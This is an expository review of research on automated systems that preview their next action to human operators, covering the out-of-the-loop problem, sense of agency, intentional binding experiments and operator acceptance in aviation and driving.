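# Showing an automation's next action before it acts: effects on acceptance, takeover and teamwork

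## What it means to show an automation's next action

Some automated systems show the person in charge what they are about to do. An aircraft system can announce a change of heading, a car can draw its planned path on the windshield, and a software agent can list the steps it will take. Such a message or picture is a preview. Psychologists and engineers study previews because they might help people accept a system, keep track of it and take over from it when it fails.

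An airliner is cruising on autopilot when another aircraft approaches from the right, on a course that will bring the two too close together. The automation detects the conflict and computes a turn that will keep them apart, and the pilot's display shows "turning left 20°". A few seconds later, the aircraft turns. The pilot hasn't touched the controls, but she is the operator because she supervises the automation and may have to step in. The text on her display is the preview, and the few seconds between its appearance and the turn are the lead time.

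Without that line, the pilot would feel the bank first and have to work out the cause. The turn could be an avoidance manoeuvre, the next leg of the programmed route or a fault, and these all feel alike from her seat. With the line, she can check the announced turn against the traffic on her screen, and if the other aircraft is in fact on the left, she has a few seconds to object. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues based two experiments on this idea in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*. They gave people supervising a simulated aircraft messages about what the system would do next, and reported gains in acceptance and performance.

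### The out-of-the-loop problem

Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues (2012) argue in *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* that automation changes the kind of work left to a person, rather than simply putting a machine's work in place of a person's. The operator moves from controlling to watching, and the equipment she watches often leaves "little or no trace of its operations" for the crew to follow. The pilot in the example may therefore not have attention to spare, even though she has less to do than one who flies by hand.

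The usual name for the problem, being "out of the loop", comes from control engineering. A control loop repeatedly senses the state of a system and responds to bring it nearer the goal. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) traces the phrase to a 1972 patent on automated aircraft control, whose inventor described cases in which the human controller "could be left out of the loop". Experiments in the following two decades found that people left out of the loop were slower to detect a change in how the controls behaved, and recovered less well, than people who had kept control by hand.

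Merat and colleagues, a working group from universities, government bodies and car makers, also offer definitions for driving. A driver who controls the car and monitors the situation is in the loop. A driver who has handed over control but still monitors the situation is on the loop. A driver who does not monitor it is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. They treat these as regions of a continuum. Their definitions also apply fairly well to the cockpit, where our pilot is on the loop as long as she follows what the autopilot and the traffic around it are doing.

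An operator who is out of the loop is slow to notice and repair a failure. Slides that NASA hosts on the psychology of such failures put noticing first in their list of breakdowns. In the aviation magazine *HindSight*, Barshi (2024) gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which was shot down in 1983, probably in part because its pilots did not recognise that the autopilot had stayed in "heading mode", in which it holds a compass direction. On that reading, the autopilot was doing what the mode prescribes, but the crew thought it was doing something else.

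Berberian and colleagues list three commonly suspected causes of such lapses. People get worse at watching for rare events as time passes, they grow complacent about equipment that has always worked, and they lose track of the situation, partly because watching is more passive than doing.

All of these problems get worse as the equipment gets better. The review article *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls this the automation conundrum. In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley writes that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. This can happen even when operators aren't lazy. Suppose that one autopilot errs every hour and another errs once in ten years. The pilot of the first keeps watching because watching often catches errors. The pilot of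 the second can look away during thousands of uneventful hours without consequence, so they may be looking away when an error finally occurs, and they will have had no recent practice at correcting one.

In the classic laboratory study *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults work at a simple flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a program watched four gauges. A gauge drifted out of its normal range sixteen times in every ten-minute block. When the program detected the fault, a red light came on and the program corrected it. When the program missed the fault, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. Failures that the automation neither detects nor announces are called silent failures.

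In every block, the program caught 14 of the 16 faults for half of the first group and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. From the second block onward, the second group found significantly more of the faults that the program missed. That group's detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth block, while the first group's stayed low. The second group still did better when the experimenters switched the program off for the last 20 minutes.

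Somewhat to the researchers' surprise, people missed faults about as often when the steady program caught 56 percent of them as when it caught 88 percent. So the experiment supports a narrower claim than the conundrum: people become less alert when they watch automation that always behaves the same way. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also do harm at reliabilities of 99 or 100 percent, which are closer to those of real equipment, but they did not test this.

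There is even less evidence from outside the laboratory. Merat and colleagues noted in 2018 that people commonly suggest that automation impairs drivers' ability to intervene, "but currently without concrete evidence". Jamieson and Skraaning concede a "frustrating discrepancy" between models that predict human performance from the level of automation and what happens in complex real systems. The out-of-the-loop problem is real enough to worry about, but its size in a given cockpit or car has to be measured.

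A preview seems like a natural remedy because it gives the operator something to check while the automation is working correctly. The gauge experiment did not involve previews, but it suggests two reasons for caution. A long run of correct previews is also steady, so a pilot who has read "turning left 20°" four hundred times without needing to object may well stop reading. And if the automation fails to detect the other aircraft, it won't plan a turn, so there will be nothing to preview.

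### Messages that resemble a preview

Designers show operators many kinds of messages, which are easy to confuse. The aircraft example makes the differences clear because a small change in wording turns one kind of message into another.

| Kind of message | In the aircraft example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | "Turning left 20°" | The automation turns the aircraft after the lead time |
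| Feedback | "Turned left 20°" | Nothing further; the turn is over |
| Explanation | "Turned left because of traffic on the right" | Nothing further; the pilot knows the reason |
| Takeover request | "Take control" | The pilot flies |
| Recommendation | "Turn left 20°" | The pilot turns the aircraft, if she agrees |

The concept closest to a preview is feedback. Good feedback about how a system's state is changing lets an operator work out its next state, while a preview shows it to her directly. The research literature does not always separate the two. Berberian and colleagues describe a preliminary experiment in which people guided a partly automated robot past obstacles in a simple video game. In some conditions the screen showed the command the automation was sending (direction, speed and a detection signal). The experimenters called this feedback about the automation's intention, although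 an intention comes before an act and feedback comes after it. The display did not affect how much in control the participants felt, but their authority over the robot and how well the task went did. This is an early null result for showing an automation's intentions. However, the display continuously showed the current command, so I would not read much into the result for previews that arrive seconds before a single, consequential turn.

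An explanation gives reasons, usually for something the system has already done. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, distinguishes explainability from the real-time display of what a system is doing. The committee thinks that when time is short, the operator's immediate decision depends on the live display, and explanations mainly improve the operator's understanding for the next occasion. A single message can both preview an action and explain it, as in "Turning left 20°, traffic on the right."

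A takeover request is an alarm that calls the operator back to manual control, usually because the automation has met a situation it cannot handle. The operator has to act on a takeover request but not on a preview. Previews are for operators who are still monitoring the automation, whereas some driving systems, as Merat and colleagues point out, require the driver only to be receptive to a takeover request, with no duty to monitor in between.

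The quickest way to tell a recommendation from a display of the automation's next action is to check what happens if the operator does nothing. A recommendation leaves the action to the operator, so if a pilot ignores "turn left 20°", the aircraft flies straight on. If she ignores "turning left 20°", the automation turns the aircraft.

### The terms in which researchers judge previews

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is going on around her. In Endsley's definition, which the National Academies adopt, it has three levels: perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot, for example, sees another aircraft on the screen, understands that the courses converge, and predicts where both aircraft will be in a minute. A preview of the automation's next action bears most directly on projection, because the pilot has to predict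 her own aircraft's path as well as the other's.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes two nearly opposite meanings of transparency. In remote control of robots, it can mean "seeing through" the machine, so that the operator works as if nothing stood between her and the distant scene. In the study of supervision, it means "seeing into" the machine, so the display shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. A preview shows the automation's next action, and can do so without showing its current action or its reasons.

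Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is. A pilot who cancels sound turns or allows a turn towards traffic is badly calibrated, so more trust is not always an improvement. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations encouraged over-reliance even when they added no meaningful information, and a preview might also encourage it.

Acceptance is how useful and satisfying people find a system, and how willing they are to use it. A crew's opinion of a system may not match how well the system serves it, so experimenters measure acceptance separately from performance. *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions*, for example, reports acceptability scores alongside confidence and performance.

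The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. It differs from the feeling that one's body is moving. When the neurosurgeon Penfield stimulated patients' brains and their limbs moved, Berberian and colleagues recall, the patients felt the movement but reported that he had "pulled it out" of them. Automation raises a milder version of this problem for pilots, who may wonder whether they or the machine turned the aircraft. Researchers measure the sense of agency through questions and, less directly, through people's perception of time. They now study it in cars too. *Examining Drivers' Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) studied 33 people as they exchanged control with an automated car in a driving simulator.

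### Four design choices

A designer adding a preview to the autopilot first has to decide what to show. The preview could give only the action, such as "Turning left 20°", or add the reason, the expected distance from the other aircraft, or the system's confidence in its calculation. More information lets the pilot check more but also gives them more to read. The National Academies found that studies of transparency varied widely in what they displayed, and that nobody yet knows which kinds of information are most valuable in real time.

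Timing mostly means how far ahead of the action the preview appears. With half a second the pilot can barely read the message, and with two minutes the traffic may have changed before the turn begins. Any preview also assumes that the operator has attention to spare, and researchers disagree about whether live information is the right kind to provide. The National Academies report that some researchers expect systems that learn to make live information more necessary, because an operator's understanding of how such a system behaves will keep going out of date. Others think that people in demanding military settings have no attention left for it, and would move the information into training and briefings beforehand or reviews afterwards.

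Form covers the channel and shape of the message, which might be text, a curved line on the traffic map, a spoken phrase or a vibration in the seat. The usual advice is to use simple graphics built into the displays that operators already use. A line on the map would save our pilot from working out where "20°" is in the sky, but she would have to be looking at the map to see it.

The remaining choice is how much power the operator has to stop the action. The pilot may only be able to read the message, she may have a button that cancels the turn during the lead time, or the aircraft may wait for her approval before turning. If she is looking elsewhere, the aircraft makes a bad turn under the first two arrangements and fails to make a good one under the third.

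## Why a preview may restore the operator's sense of control

Some researchers expect a pilot who sees the message "turning left 20°" to feel more in control, even if she cannot cancel the turn and so has no more power over the aircraft. Their argument starts from simple voluntary actions, such as pressing a key to make a coloured patch appear, and extends to cockpits in several steps.

### Predicting the outcome

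Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, describes two influential explanations of the sense of agency. One of them, the comparator model, is based on how the brain controls movement. When a person decides to press a key, her brain sends a command to the finger and uses a copy of that command to predict what she will feel and see. After the finger moves, the brain compares the prediction with what she actually feels and sees. If they match, she feels that she pressed the key, and if they don't, that feeling weakens.

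Experimenters can disrupt the match on purpose. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick et al., 2014) reviews an experiment in which people steered a cursor with a joystick while the computer bent its path. Once the path deviated by more than 50 degrees, they attributed the movement to someone else. People also tend to report less control the longer they wait for the result of a key press.

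A strict reading of the comparator model suggests that previews are unlikely to restore the operator's sense of control. When the autopilot turns the aircraft, the pilot's brain has issued no command, so it has no copy of one from which to predict the result.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed an explanation for the sense of control that doesn't require a person to give a command. In his theory of apparent mental causation, people feel that they caused an action if they thought of it just beforehand, the thought fits the action, and nothing else seems a likely cause. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, describe an experiment that illustrates this. Participants stood still and watched themselves in a mirror while a helper standing right behind them stretched out both arms and made a series of movements. Participants who heard an instruction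 before each movement reported some control over the helper's hands.

Of all the basic research, this experiment comes closest to a preview. Advance notice of another person's action was enough to give participants some feeling of control, even though they did nothing themselves. But the helper's arms appeared in the mirror roughly where the participant's own would have been, whereas a banking airliner doesn't look like part of the operator's body. A preview also fits Wegner's third condition poorly, because "turning left 20°" points to the automation as the likely cause.

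Moore and his collaborators combine the two explanations. In their cue integration theory, the brain draws on several sources of information about who caused an event and gives the most weight to the most reliable. If that is right, a supervising pilot should depend more on outside information, such as a preview, because she gets no useful information from her own muscles.

### Choosing the action

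A person can compare a prediction with the result only after the result occurs. Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014) argue in *From action intentions to action effects* that part of the sense of control arises earlier, while the person is still choosing what to do. When the choice comes easily, she feels more in control of what follows.

Their main evidence is a priming experiment by Wenke and colleagues. Participants pressed a left or right key to match an arrow on the screen. Just before that arrow appeared, another arrow (the prime) flashed too briefly for them to notice. The prime was compatible if it pointed the same way as the visible arrow and incompatible if it pointed the other way. Each key press made a coloured patch appear after a varying delay, and at the end of each block participants rated how much control they had over each colour.

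The colour that appeared depended on whether the key press agreed with the hidden prime, so participants could not predict it from the prime or the key alone. They still felt more control over the colours that followed compatible primes. Those primes had only made the key press easier to choose, so better prediction of the outcome can't explain the difference.

Chambon and Haggard tested a simpler explanation, that people respond faster after compatible primes and notice their own speed. They lengthened the gap between the mask that hides the prime and the visible arrow, which makes compatible primes slow people down. Participants still felt more control after compatible primes, although they were slower and made more mistakes. In a later experiment, the researchers applied a magnetic pulse to the angular gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain. The pulse abolished the effect of the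 primes on felt control if it came while participants were selecting the action, but not if it came shortly after the colour appeared.

People also seem to largely keep their sense of control if either the choice is easy or the outcome is predictable. When each key produced its usual colour on about two thirds of trials, control ratings dropped sharply only if the choice was difficult and the colour unexpected.

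Sidarus, Vuorre and colleagues (2017), in *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency*, found the same tendency in a computer game. Making the choice of action harder lowered judgements of control in three experiments. The effect doesn't always appear, however. *Modulation of Reaction Times and Sense of Agency via Subliminal Priming* (2020) reports no significant effect of hidden primes on control ratings, either in patients with functional movement disorders, who lose normal control of their movements, or in the comparison group.

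### From a prime to a machine's announcement

Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, apply these findings to automation. They write that automation tends to set off chains of events that operators cannot relate to the system's intentions, so they cannot predict what comes next. If predictability and ease of choice strengthen the sense of agency, then displaying the system's intention before it acts should restore some of the agency operators lost to automation. They cite one direct test, the message experiments of Le Goff and colleagues.

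They also explain why the feeling of control matters. People pay more attention to events they feel they control, and the brain responds less strongly to errors when the sense of agency is low. A pilot who feels responsible for a turn might therefore be quicker to notice that it is the wrong one, which an out-of-the-loop operator fails to do.

The priming result may not carry over to the cockpit, because there the autopilot makes the choice. Wenke's participants chose a key and pressed it themselves, and the prime made that choice easier. A preview can ease the pilot's choice only if she is making one, perhaps because she is working out her own solution to the conflict or deciding whether to let the turn go ahead.

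The difference between the invisible primes and a visible preview matters less. *Time for Action* (2020) describes an experiment in which visible arrows also raised participants' ratings of control when the arrows pointed towards the correct response.

It is more troubling that the primes changed participants' sense of control without changing their actual influence over the colours. Chambon and colleagues call this an illusion of control, though a useful one, because in daily life people who know at once what to do usually get the result they want. Pagliari and colleagues accept that a display could create such an illusion, and think designers have to weigh the ethical problem against the benefit of keeping the operator engaged. That benefit is doubtful if the illusion leads the pilot to believe that she can stop a turn when she can't.

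### Measuring the feeling in milliseconds

Researchers can ask people how much control they felt, but people may guess what the experimenter hopes to hear. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, point out that people who notice several conditions tend to rate them differently even when they felt alike. Many experimenters therefore add an indirect measure, intentional binding. When people cause an event by a voluntary act, they perceive the act as later and the event as earlier than they otherwise would, so the interval between them seems shorter.

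In the original procedure, a participant watches a clock hand that goes round once every 2,560 milliseconds. In baseline blocks, she either presses a key or hears an unrelated tone, and reports where the hand was at that moment. In other blocks, her key press causes the tone 250 milliseconds later, and she reports where the hand was at the press or at the tone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the baseline she judges the press to be 5 milliseconds earlier than it was and the tone 10 milliseconds later. When the press causes the tone, she judges the press to be 15 milliseconds later than it was and the tone 30 milliseconds earlier. Her estimate of the press has moved 20 milliseconds towards the tone, and her estimate of the tone 40 milliseconds towards the press. The interval between them, which would have seemed to last 265 milliseconds, now seems to last 205. Binding is this 60-millisecond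 difference, about eight degrees on the clock face. Because individual reports are noisy, experimenters need many trials to detect a shift of this size.

A quicker method asks people to estimate the whole interval without a clock. It can't show which of the two events seemed to shift in time, but it suits tasks in which the participant already has a screen to watch.

### The flight-simulator experiment

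*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used this quicker method to test how the sense of agency changes as an autopilot takes over more of the work. The 13 participants, from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, had no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. They followed a simulated aircraft along a planned route on one screen and had an autopilot panel on another.

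On each trial, another aircraft appeared on the route and the system marked it with a red circle. The participant or the system then had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. A green light and a short sound signalled that the heading was engaged. After a delay, the screen showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict, and the participant estimated the length of the delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. The experimenters told participants that it could last from 1 to 2,999 milliseconds, but used only delays of 750, 1,500 and 2,250 milliseconds.

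The automation always detected the conflict. The four levels of automation differed in who did the rest:

| Level | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision | Automation | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision and setting | Automation | Automation | Participant |
| Full automation | Automation | Automation | Automation |

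Participants completed nine trials at each level, with the levels in random order. After each set of nine, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the avoidance manoeuvre, from 0 (no involvement) to 3 (strong involvement).

Estimates of the delay grew longer with each step up in automation, and all the differences between levels were significant. The level of automation accounted for 69 percent of the variation in estimates that remained after setting the other factors aside (F(3,36) = 26.15). Ratings of control fell with each step, and the level of automation accounted for 79 percent of their variation on the same measure (F(3,36) = 46.20). Berberian and colleagues also correlated each participant's delay estimates with their control ratings across the four levels. The average correlation was −0.84, so participants tended to feel less in control at the levels where the delay seemed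 longer.

The most informative comparison is among the three levels at which participants still pressed the button. The button press and the interval they judged were the same at each level, but the interval seemed shorter when participants had chosen and set the heading themselves. Berberian and colleagues conclude that planning and selecting an action contribute to the sense of agency, as does carrying it out. This fits the priming experiments well.

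Full automation is harder to compare with the other levels, because participants pressed nothing and timed the delay from the green light. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only four points per person. Any two measures that move steadily in opposite directions over four points will correlate strongly, whether or not they measure the same thing.

The delays raise another doubt, because automation made a significant difference only at the two longer ones, not at 750 milliseconds. In simple key-and-tone experiments, according to Limerick and colleagues, binding breaks down beyond about 650 milliseconds. Berberian and colleagues suggest that the window in which binding occurs depends on the task. People who have just worked out a heading and turned a wheel may also have less attention left for the passing of time, which would make a long delay seem shorter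 for reasons unrelated to agency. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Under automatic decision, the navigation display showed the heading that would avoid the conflict before the participant set it. Participants knew what was about to happen and carried it out by hand, but they still felt less control than when they had made the choice. However, the four levels did not compare having a preview with having none.

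### When assistance raises felt control

Experiments on continuous control suggest that automation does not always weaken the sense of agency, which complicates the idea that a preview might help restore it. Wen and colleagues asked 17 students to steer a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible with two keys. The dot responded 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds after each key press. In half of the trials, unknown to the students, the computer ignored commands that would have turned the dot away from the square once the dot was heading roughly the right way.

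The computer discarded between 31.5 and 50.4 percent of the students' commands in these trials, depending on the delay, and only one student noticed. At the two longer delays, where the assistance made them faster, students rated their control higher with it than without it. At the 100-millisecond delay, the assistance didn't improve their performance or change their ratings. Wen and colleagues infer that people reason backwards from success, so students who saw the dot reach the square concluded that they had been steering it.

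Since performance and ratings both changed with the assistance, this experiment cannot prove that one caused the other. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018) come closer to doing so in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*. Their participants also steered a dot to a target, but the target switched unpredictably between two colours, and its colour when the dot arrived determined whether the trial succeeded. Successful and failed trials were therefore almost identical to steer, yet participants reported more control after successes.

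Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, tested how much a computer can assist people before they feel less in control. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar while the computer removed a fixed share of their error. In a first group of 30, people felt more in control when the computer removed 33 percent of the error than when they steered unassisted, and removing 66 percent brought no further gain. When the cursor tracked the bar perfectly whatever the joystick did, they felt less in control than when unassisted, although they rated their performance very highly. In a second group of 30, felt control at 80, 85 and 90 percent did not differ significantly from unassisted steering, and at 95 percent it was lower. The point at which felt control drops probably depends on the task. Ueda and colleagues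 suggest that it would come later when steering a tanker, for example, because the long lag between steering and turning makes it hard to tell whether the operator or the automation caused the turn.

Interval estimates are also mixed here. In experiments that Limerick and colleagues review, people pointing at targets with a mouse still showed binding with mild assistance, but much less with medium and high assistance. Kumar and Srinivasan found that binding fell with increasing automation when people missed the target but not when they hit it.

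These results are compatible with those from the flight simulator if people claim credit for a good outcome as long as they were doing something that could have produced it. The students kept pressing keys, and most did not know that a computer was helping, whereas each step up in automation in the simulator visibly removed part of the participant's job. The help doesn't have to be hidden, though. Pagliari and colleagues describe a similar steering experiment in which felt control rose with assistance even after the experimenters had told participants about it.

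A pilot watching an autopilot is like the simulator participants, in that her hands are idle and she can clearly see what the machine contributes. A preview makes that contribution even more obvious. For a preview to raise her sense of agency as assistance does, it would have to help her do something better, such as spot a turn towards traffic.

### Agency or causation

Much of this evidence depends on the disputed claim that binding measures agency. The original argument for that claim was that binding disappears when the movement is involuntary. When experimenters made a participant's finger move with a magnetic pulse to the brain, the movement and the tone seemed further apart in time.

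Critics think the interval shortens because people believe that one event caused the other. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (2024) cites a finding that the interval no longer shrinks if people believe their key press did not cause the tone. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (2022) argues that the early experiments had methodological flaws, that later ones found comparable binding without any intended action, and that intention makes at most a small difference.

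Binding also occurs in people who only watch. In *The developmental profile of temporal binding* (2020), children and adults judged a delay as shorter when the experimenter caused the effect than when the two events were unrelated, and as shorter still when they caused the effect themselves. In *Attribution of Intentional Causation Influences the Perception of Observed Movements* (2013), observers estimated the interval at 542 milliseconds on average when they took a movement they saw to be an intentional cause, and at 560 when they took it to be unintentional. Perceived causation probably accounts for most of the binding, and acting oneself adds to it.

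If a preview makes the interval between the autopilot's turn and the "conflict resolved" message seem shorter to a pilot who has touched nothing, she may feel more in control. Or the preview may only have helped her understand that the turn solved the problem.

However, causation alone does not easily explain the flight simulator results. At three of the four levels, the participant's button press engaged the manoeuvre, so the causal link between the press and the outcome was the same, yet the estimates differed. The causal view could explain this only if people regard their press as less of a cause when a machine has picked the heading, and the two views would then be hard to tell apart.

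The role of prediction in binding is also uncertain. Moore describes an experiment in which a key press usually produced a tone. Binding appeared even on the trials without a tone, which suggests that expecting an effect is enough. But Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, found that being able to predict which effect would follow made no difference to binding. If they are right, measuring binding could fail to capture what a preview provides, which is knowledge of the coming manoeuvre.

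In an experiment that Limerick and colleagues review, people shared a task with a hidden partner, either a human or a computer. They showed binding with the human partner whoever had caused the tone, but none with the computer, even when they knew they had caused the tone themselves. Researchers testing whether a preview restores felt control should therefore collect direct ratings as well as interval estimates, and be wary if only one of them changes.

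### Control or foresight

An airline passenger who hears the captain announce a descent can predict what the aircraft will do but has no control over it. A preview can give an operator a sense of control only if something also connects the predicted action to the operator.

In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), participants played a game in which a balloon inflated on a screen and earned money with every pump until it burst. They could stop it at any time to keep their earnings. When 43 students chose which key would start the inflation, and when, they rated their control at 5.12 out of 7. The rating fell to 4.58 when the computer prescribed the key, to 4.10 when it also prescribed the moment, and to 3.77 when the balloon started by itself. In that last condition, a line of text before each trial told students that inflation would begin automatically at a random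 time, so they felt the least control despite this vague advance notice. There was no version without the text, so the notice may have helped a little, but it did not make up for losing the choice.

In another experiment, the computer flashed a warning when the balloon was about halfway to bursting, and people who pressed the space bar in time saved their money. Among 51 students, felt control rose from 3.46 when the warning appeared on 20 percent of trials to 3.72 at 50 percent and 3.91 at 80 percent. The gain was less than half a point, but it came from information about the near future that people could act on.

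Wen, Kuroki and Asama suggest how foreseeing a car's movement might make people feel in control even when they aren't steering. A driver's predictions will never quite match the motion of a partly automated car, so they think the feeling depends on a higher-level comparison between the car's movement and the driver's intention. If so, the effect of a preview on our pilot would depend on what she already had in mind. If she has seen the traffic on the right and wants to go left, "turning left 20°" matches her intention, and the turn may feel partly hers. If she hasn't been watching, the message may give her an intention to adopt, as the instructions did for the people in front of the mirror, but that is a weaker basis for feeling in control, and it gives her no way to know whether the turn is right.

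If the preview shows a left turn and the operator wants to turn right, it should lower her sense of control seconds before the aircraft moves. If she can't cancel the turn, that drop would be accurate, and a message that reassured her would do her a disservice.

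## Whether previews make people accept a system

Operators who don't accept an automated system may never give it a task, and can often switch it off, in which case its previews help nobody. Researchers therefore also ask whether seeing a preview such as "turning left 20°" makes a pilot more willing to leave the turn to the autopilot. Pagliari and colleagues note that operators may not accept even a reliable, efficient and useful system, because people want to feel in charge of what they use.

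### How researchers score acceptance

The best-known acceptance questionnaire comes from driving research, and was published by Van der Laan, Heino and de Waard in 1997. Pagliari and colleagues report that the three wrote it because they saw no point in building an intelligent co-driver that drivers never switch on.

People fill in the questionnaire after using a system. It has nine pairs of opposite words, and for each pair they choose one of five steps between the words, scored from −2 to +2. Five pairs measure how useful the system seems: useful or useless, good or bad, effective or superfluous, assisting or worthless, and raising alertness or sleep-inducing. The other four measure how satisfying it is: pleasant or unpleasant, nice or annoying, likeable or irritating, and desirable or undesirable. The experimenter averages each set to give every person a usefulness score and a satisfaction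 score.

Suppose our pilot flies for an hour with previews that each come with a loud chime. She rates the system +2 for useful, +1 each for good, effective and assisting, and −1 for raising alertness, so her usefulness score is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. She rates it 0 for pleasant, −2 for nice, −1 for likeable and +1 for desirable, so her satisfaction score is −2 ÷ 4 = −0.5. She finds the previews useful but somewhat dislikes them. A designer who saw both scores might keep the text and drop the chime. Asking only whether she liked the system would have missed this difference.

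Both scores are opinions, though, and none of the nine pairs concerns whether the system's decisions were right or whether the operator could have overruled them. A pilot can fill in the questionnaire after an hour in which the autopilot happened to make no mistakes, even though she has little basis for judging how it would handle a difficult conflict.

### The experiments with and without messages

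The most direct test of previews is the pair of aircraft-supervision experiments by Le Goff and colleagues. According to their abstract, the previews, which they call "prime messages", improved acceptance and performance. The term recalls the hidden arrows in the key-press experiments.

These two experiments are more like cockpit work than any of the key-press experiments, because the participants were supervising a machine. The abstract gives only the direction of the results, without the number of participants, wording of the messages, lead time or effect size. On a scale from −2 to +2, gains of a tenth of a point and of a whole point could both count as a benefit, but only the larger gain would be likely to change whether a crew leaves a system on.

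The result for felt control is also less clear than later summaries suggest. The abstract lists control among the outcomes tested, but describes the messages as benefiting only acceptance and performance. The conclusion mentions felt control as something designers could maintain by following the same principles. Pagliari and colleagues later describe the study as improving acceptability and the sense of control. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (2023), Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian credit the messages with improving all three outcomes. Felt control probably did rise. But Berberian is an author of all three papers, so the later accounts come from someone who knows the data well and aren't independent confirmation.

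SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a report from a European aviation project in which Berberian's laboratory, ONERA, is a partner, attributes a further finding to the study. Messages about what a movement was for in the present situation (the proximal intention), such as passing behind the other aircraft, reportedly raised felt control more than messages about only the movement itself (the motor intention), such as rolling left. The same passage mentions an improvement in bodily ownership, the feeling that a body part is one's own, which seems an odd thing to measure in people supervising an aircraft. The passage may have merged two studies, so the finding needs checking against the original experiments.

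Le Goff and colleagues present their work as a response to the out-of-the-loop problem, but their abstract does not report how participants coped with a failure, or whether the simulated system ever failed. The reported gain in performance is therefore not yet evidence that previews help people recover from failures. "Performance" in a supervision task could mean noticing a conflict between two aircraft, responding quickly, or repairing the automation's mistakes, and a preview could improve the first without improving the last. For example, a pilot who reads "turning left 20°" may find the other aircraft sooner because the message prompts her to look for one, but be no better at spotting an aircraft that the autopilot has missed.

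Previews may raise acceptance for reasons other than letting people know what will happen next. Supervising an aircraft is dull, and any message might make a system seem more responsive. Participants who realise that the experiment is about the messages might also rate the system more favourably. Comparing previews with messages that appear just after each turn would help to separate these effects from the value of advance notice. If "turned left 20°" raised acceptance as much as "turning left 20°", people would be responding to being kept informed, and the lead time would matter little.

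### Showing how sure the system is

A system can also show how likely its choice is to be right. Vantrepotte and colleagues tested this with an obstacle-avoidance task in *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022). Participants watched a field of dots for 800 milliseconds. Some dots drifted together to the left or right while the rest moved at random. The drifting group represented an obstacle, which participants had to avoid by pressing an arrow key.

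On some trials the participants chose the direction, and on others the system imposed one and they had to press the corresponding key. The experimenters also varied whether the screen showed a number for the system's confidence in a direction. They measured the sense of agency by asking participants about it and by having them estimate the interval between the key press and a sound.

When systems displayed their confidence, participants had a stronger sense of agency, were more confident in the decisions and performed better. They also rated these systems more favourably and reported putting less effort into controlling the task. The same group planned its next experiment with enough participants to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, a figure based on this experiment. By the usual conventions, that is between a small and a medium effect.

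This comparison differs from Le Goff and colleagues'. When the system imposed a direction, participants learned the direction before they pressed the key, whether or not they also saw a confidence figure. The experiment therefore shows what a confidence figure adds to a preview, but not what the preview itself adds. Participants also carried out every choice by hand, whereas our pilot's hands are idle. When participants chose for themselves, the confidence figures worked more like a recommendation.

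### Making the system more or less reliable

A displayed confidence of 90 helps only if the system is usually right when it displays 90. Vantrepotte and colleagues therefore repeated the dot task in 2023 with systems of different reliability. They recruited 40 people in Paris and analysed data from 34, excluding six whose interval estimates hardly followed the real intervals. Each person came for two sessions of two hours.

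The least reliable system was on average worse at the task than the participants, the middle one was about as good, and the most reliable one was better. The experimenters adjusted the displayed confidence to each system's reliability and the difficulty of the trial, so that the numbers were accurate. They hid the numbers in half of the trials. Each trial began with the message "You choose" or "The system chooses". After each trial, a green tick or a red cross showed whether the choice had been right, so participants could learn how good each system was.

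At the end of each block of trials, participants rated the system's usefulness and how satisfied they were with it, on a scale from "not at all" to "completely". The average scores were as follows:

| Condition | Usefulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Least reliable system | 45.1 | 38.7 |
| Middle system | 55.2 | about 60 |
| Most reliable system | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| Confidence hidden | 54.0 | 55.3 |
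| Confidence shown | 58.8 | 59.6 |

The paper lists a satisfaction score of 38.69 for the middle system, almost the same as for the worst one. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the other averages imply about 60.

Showing the system's confidence raised usefulness and satisfaction scores by four to five points each. Going from the worst system to the best raised usefulness by about 22 points and satisfaction by about 35. Both effects were statistically significant, but people cared far more about whether the system was right than about whether it showed its confidence. On the measure the flight-simulator experiment used, reliability accounted for 84 percent of the variation in satisfaction and the display for 17 percent.

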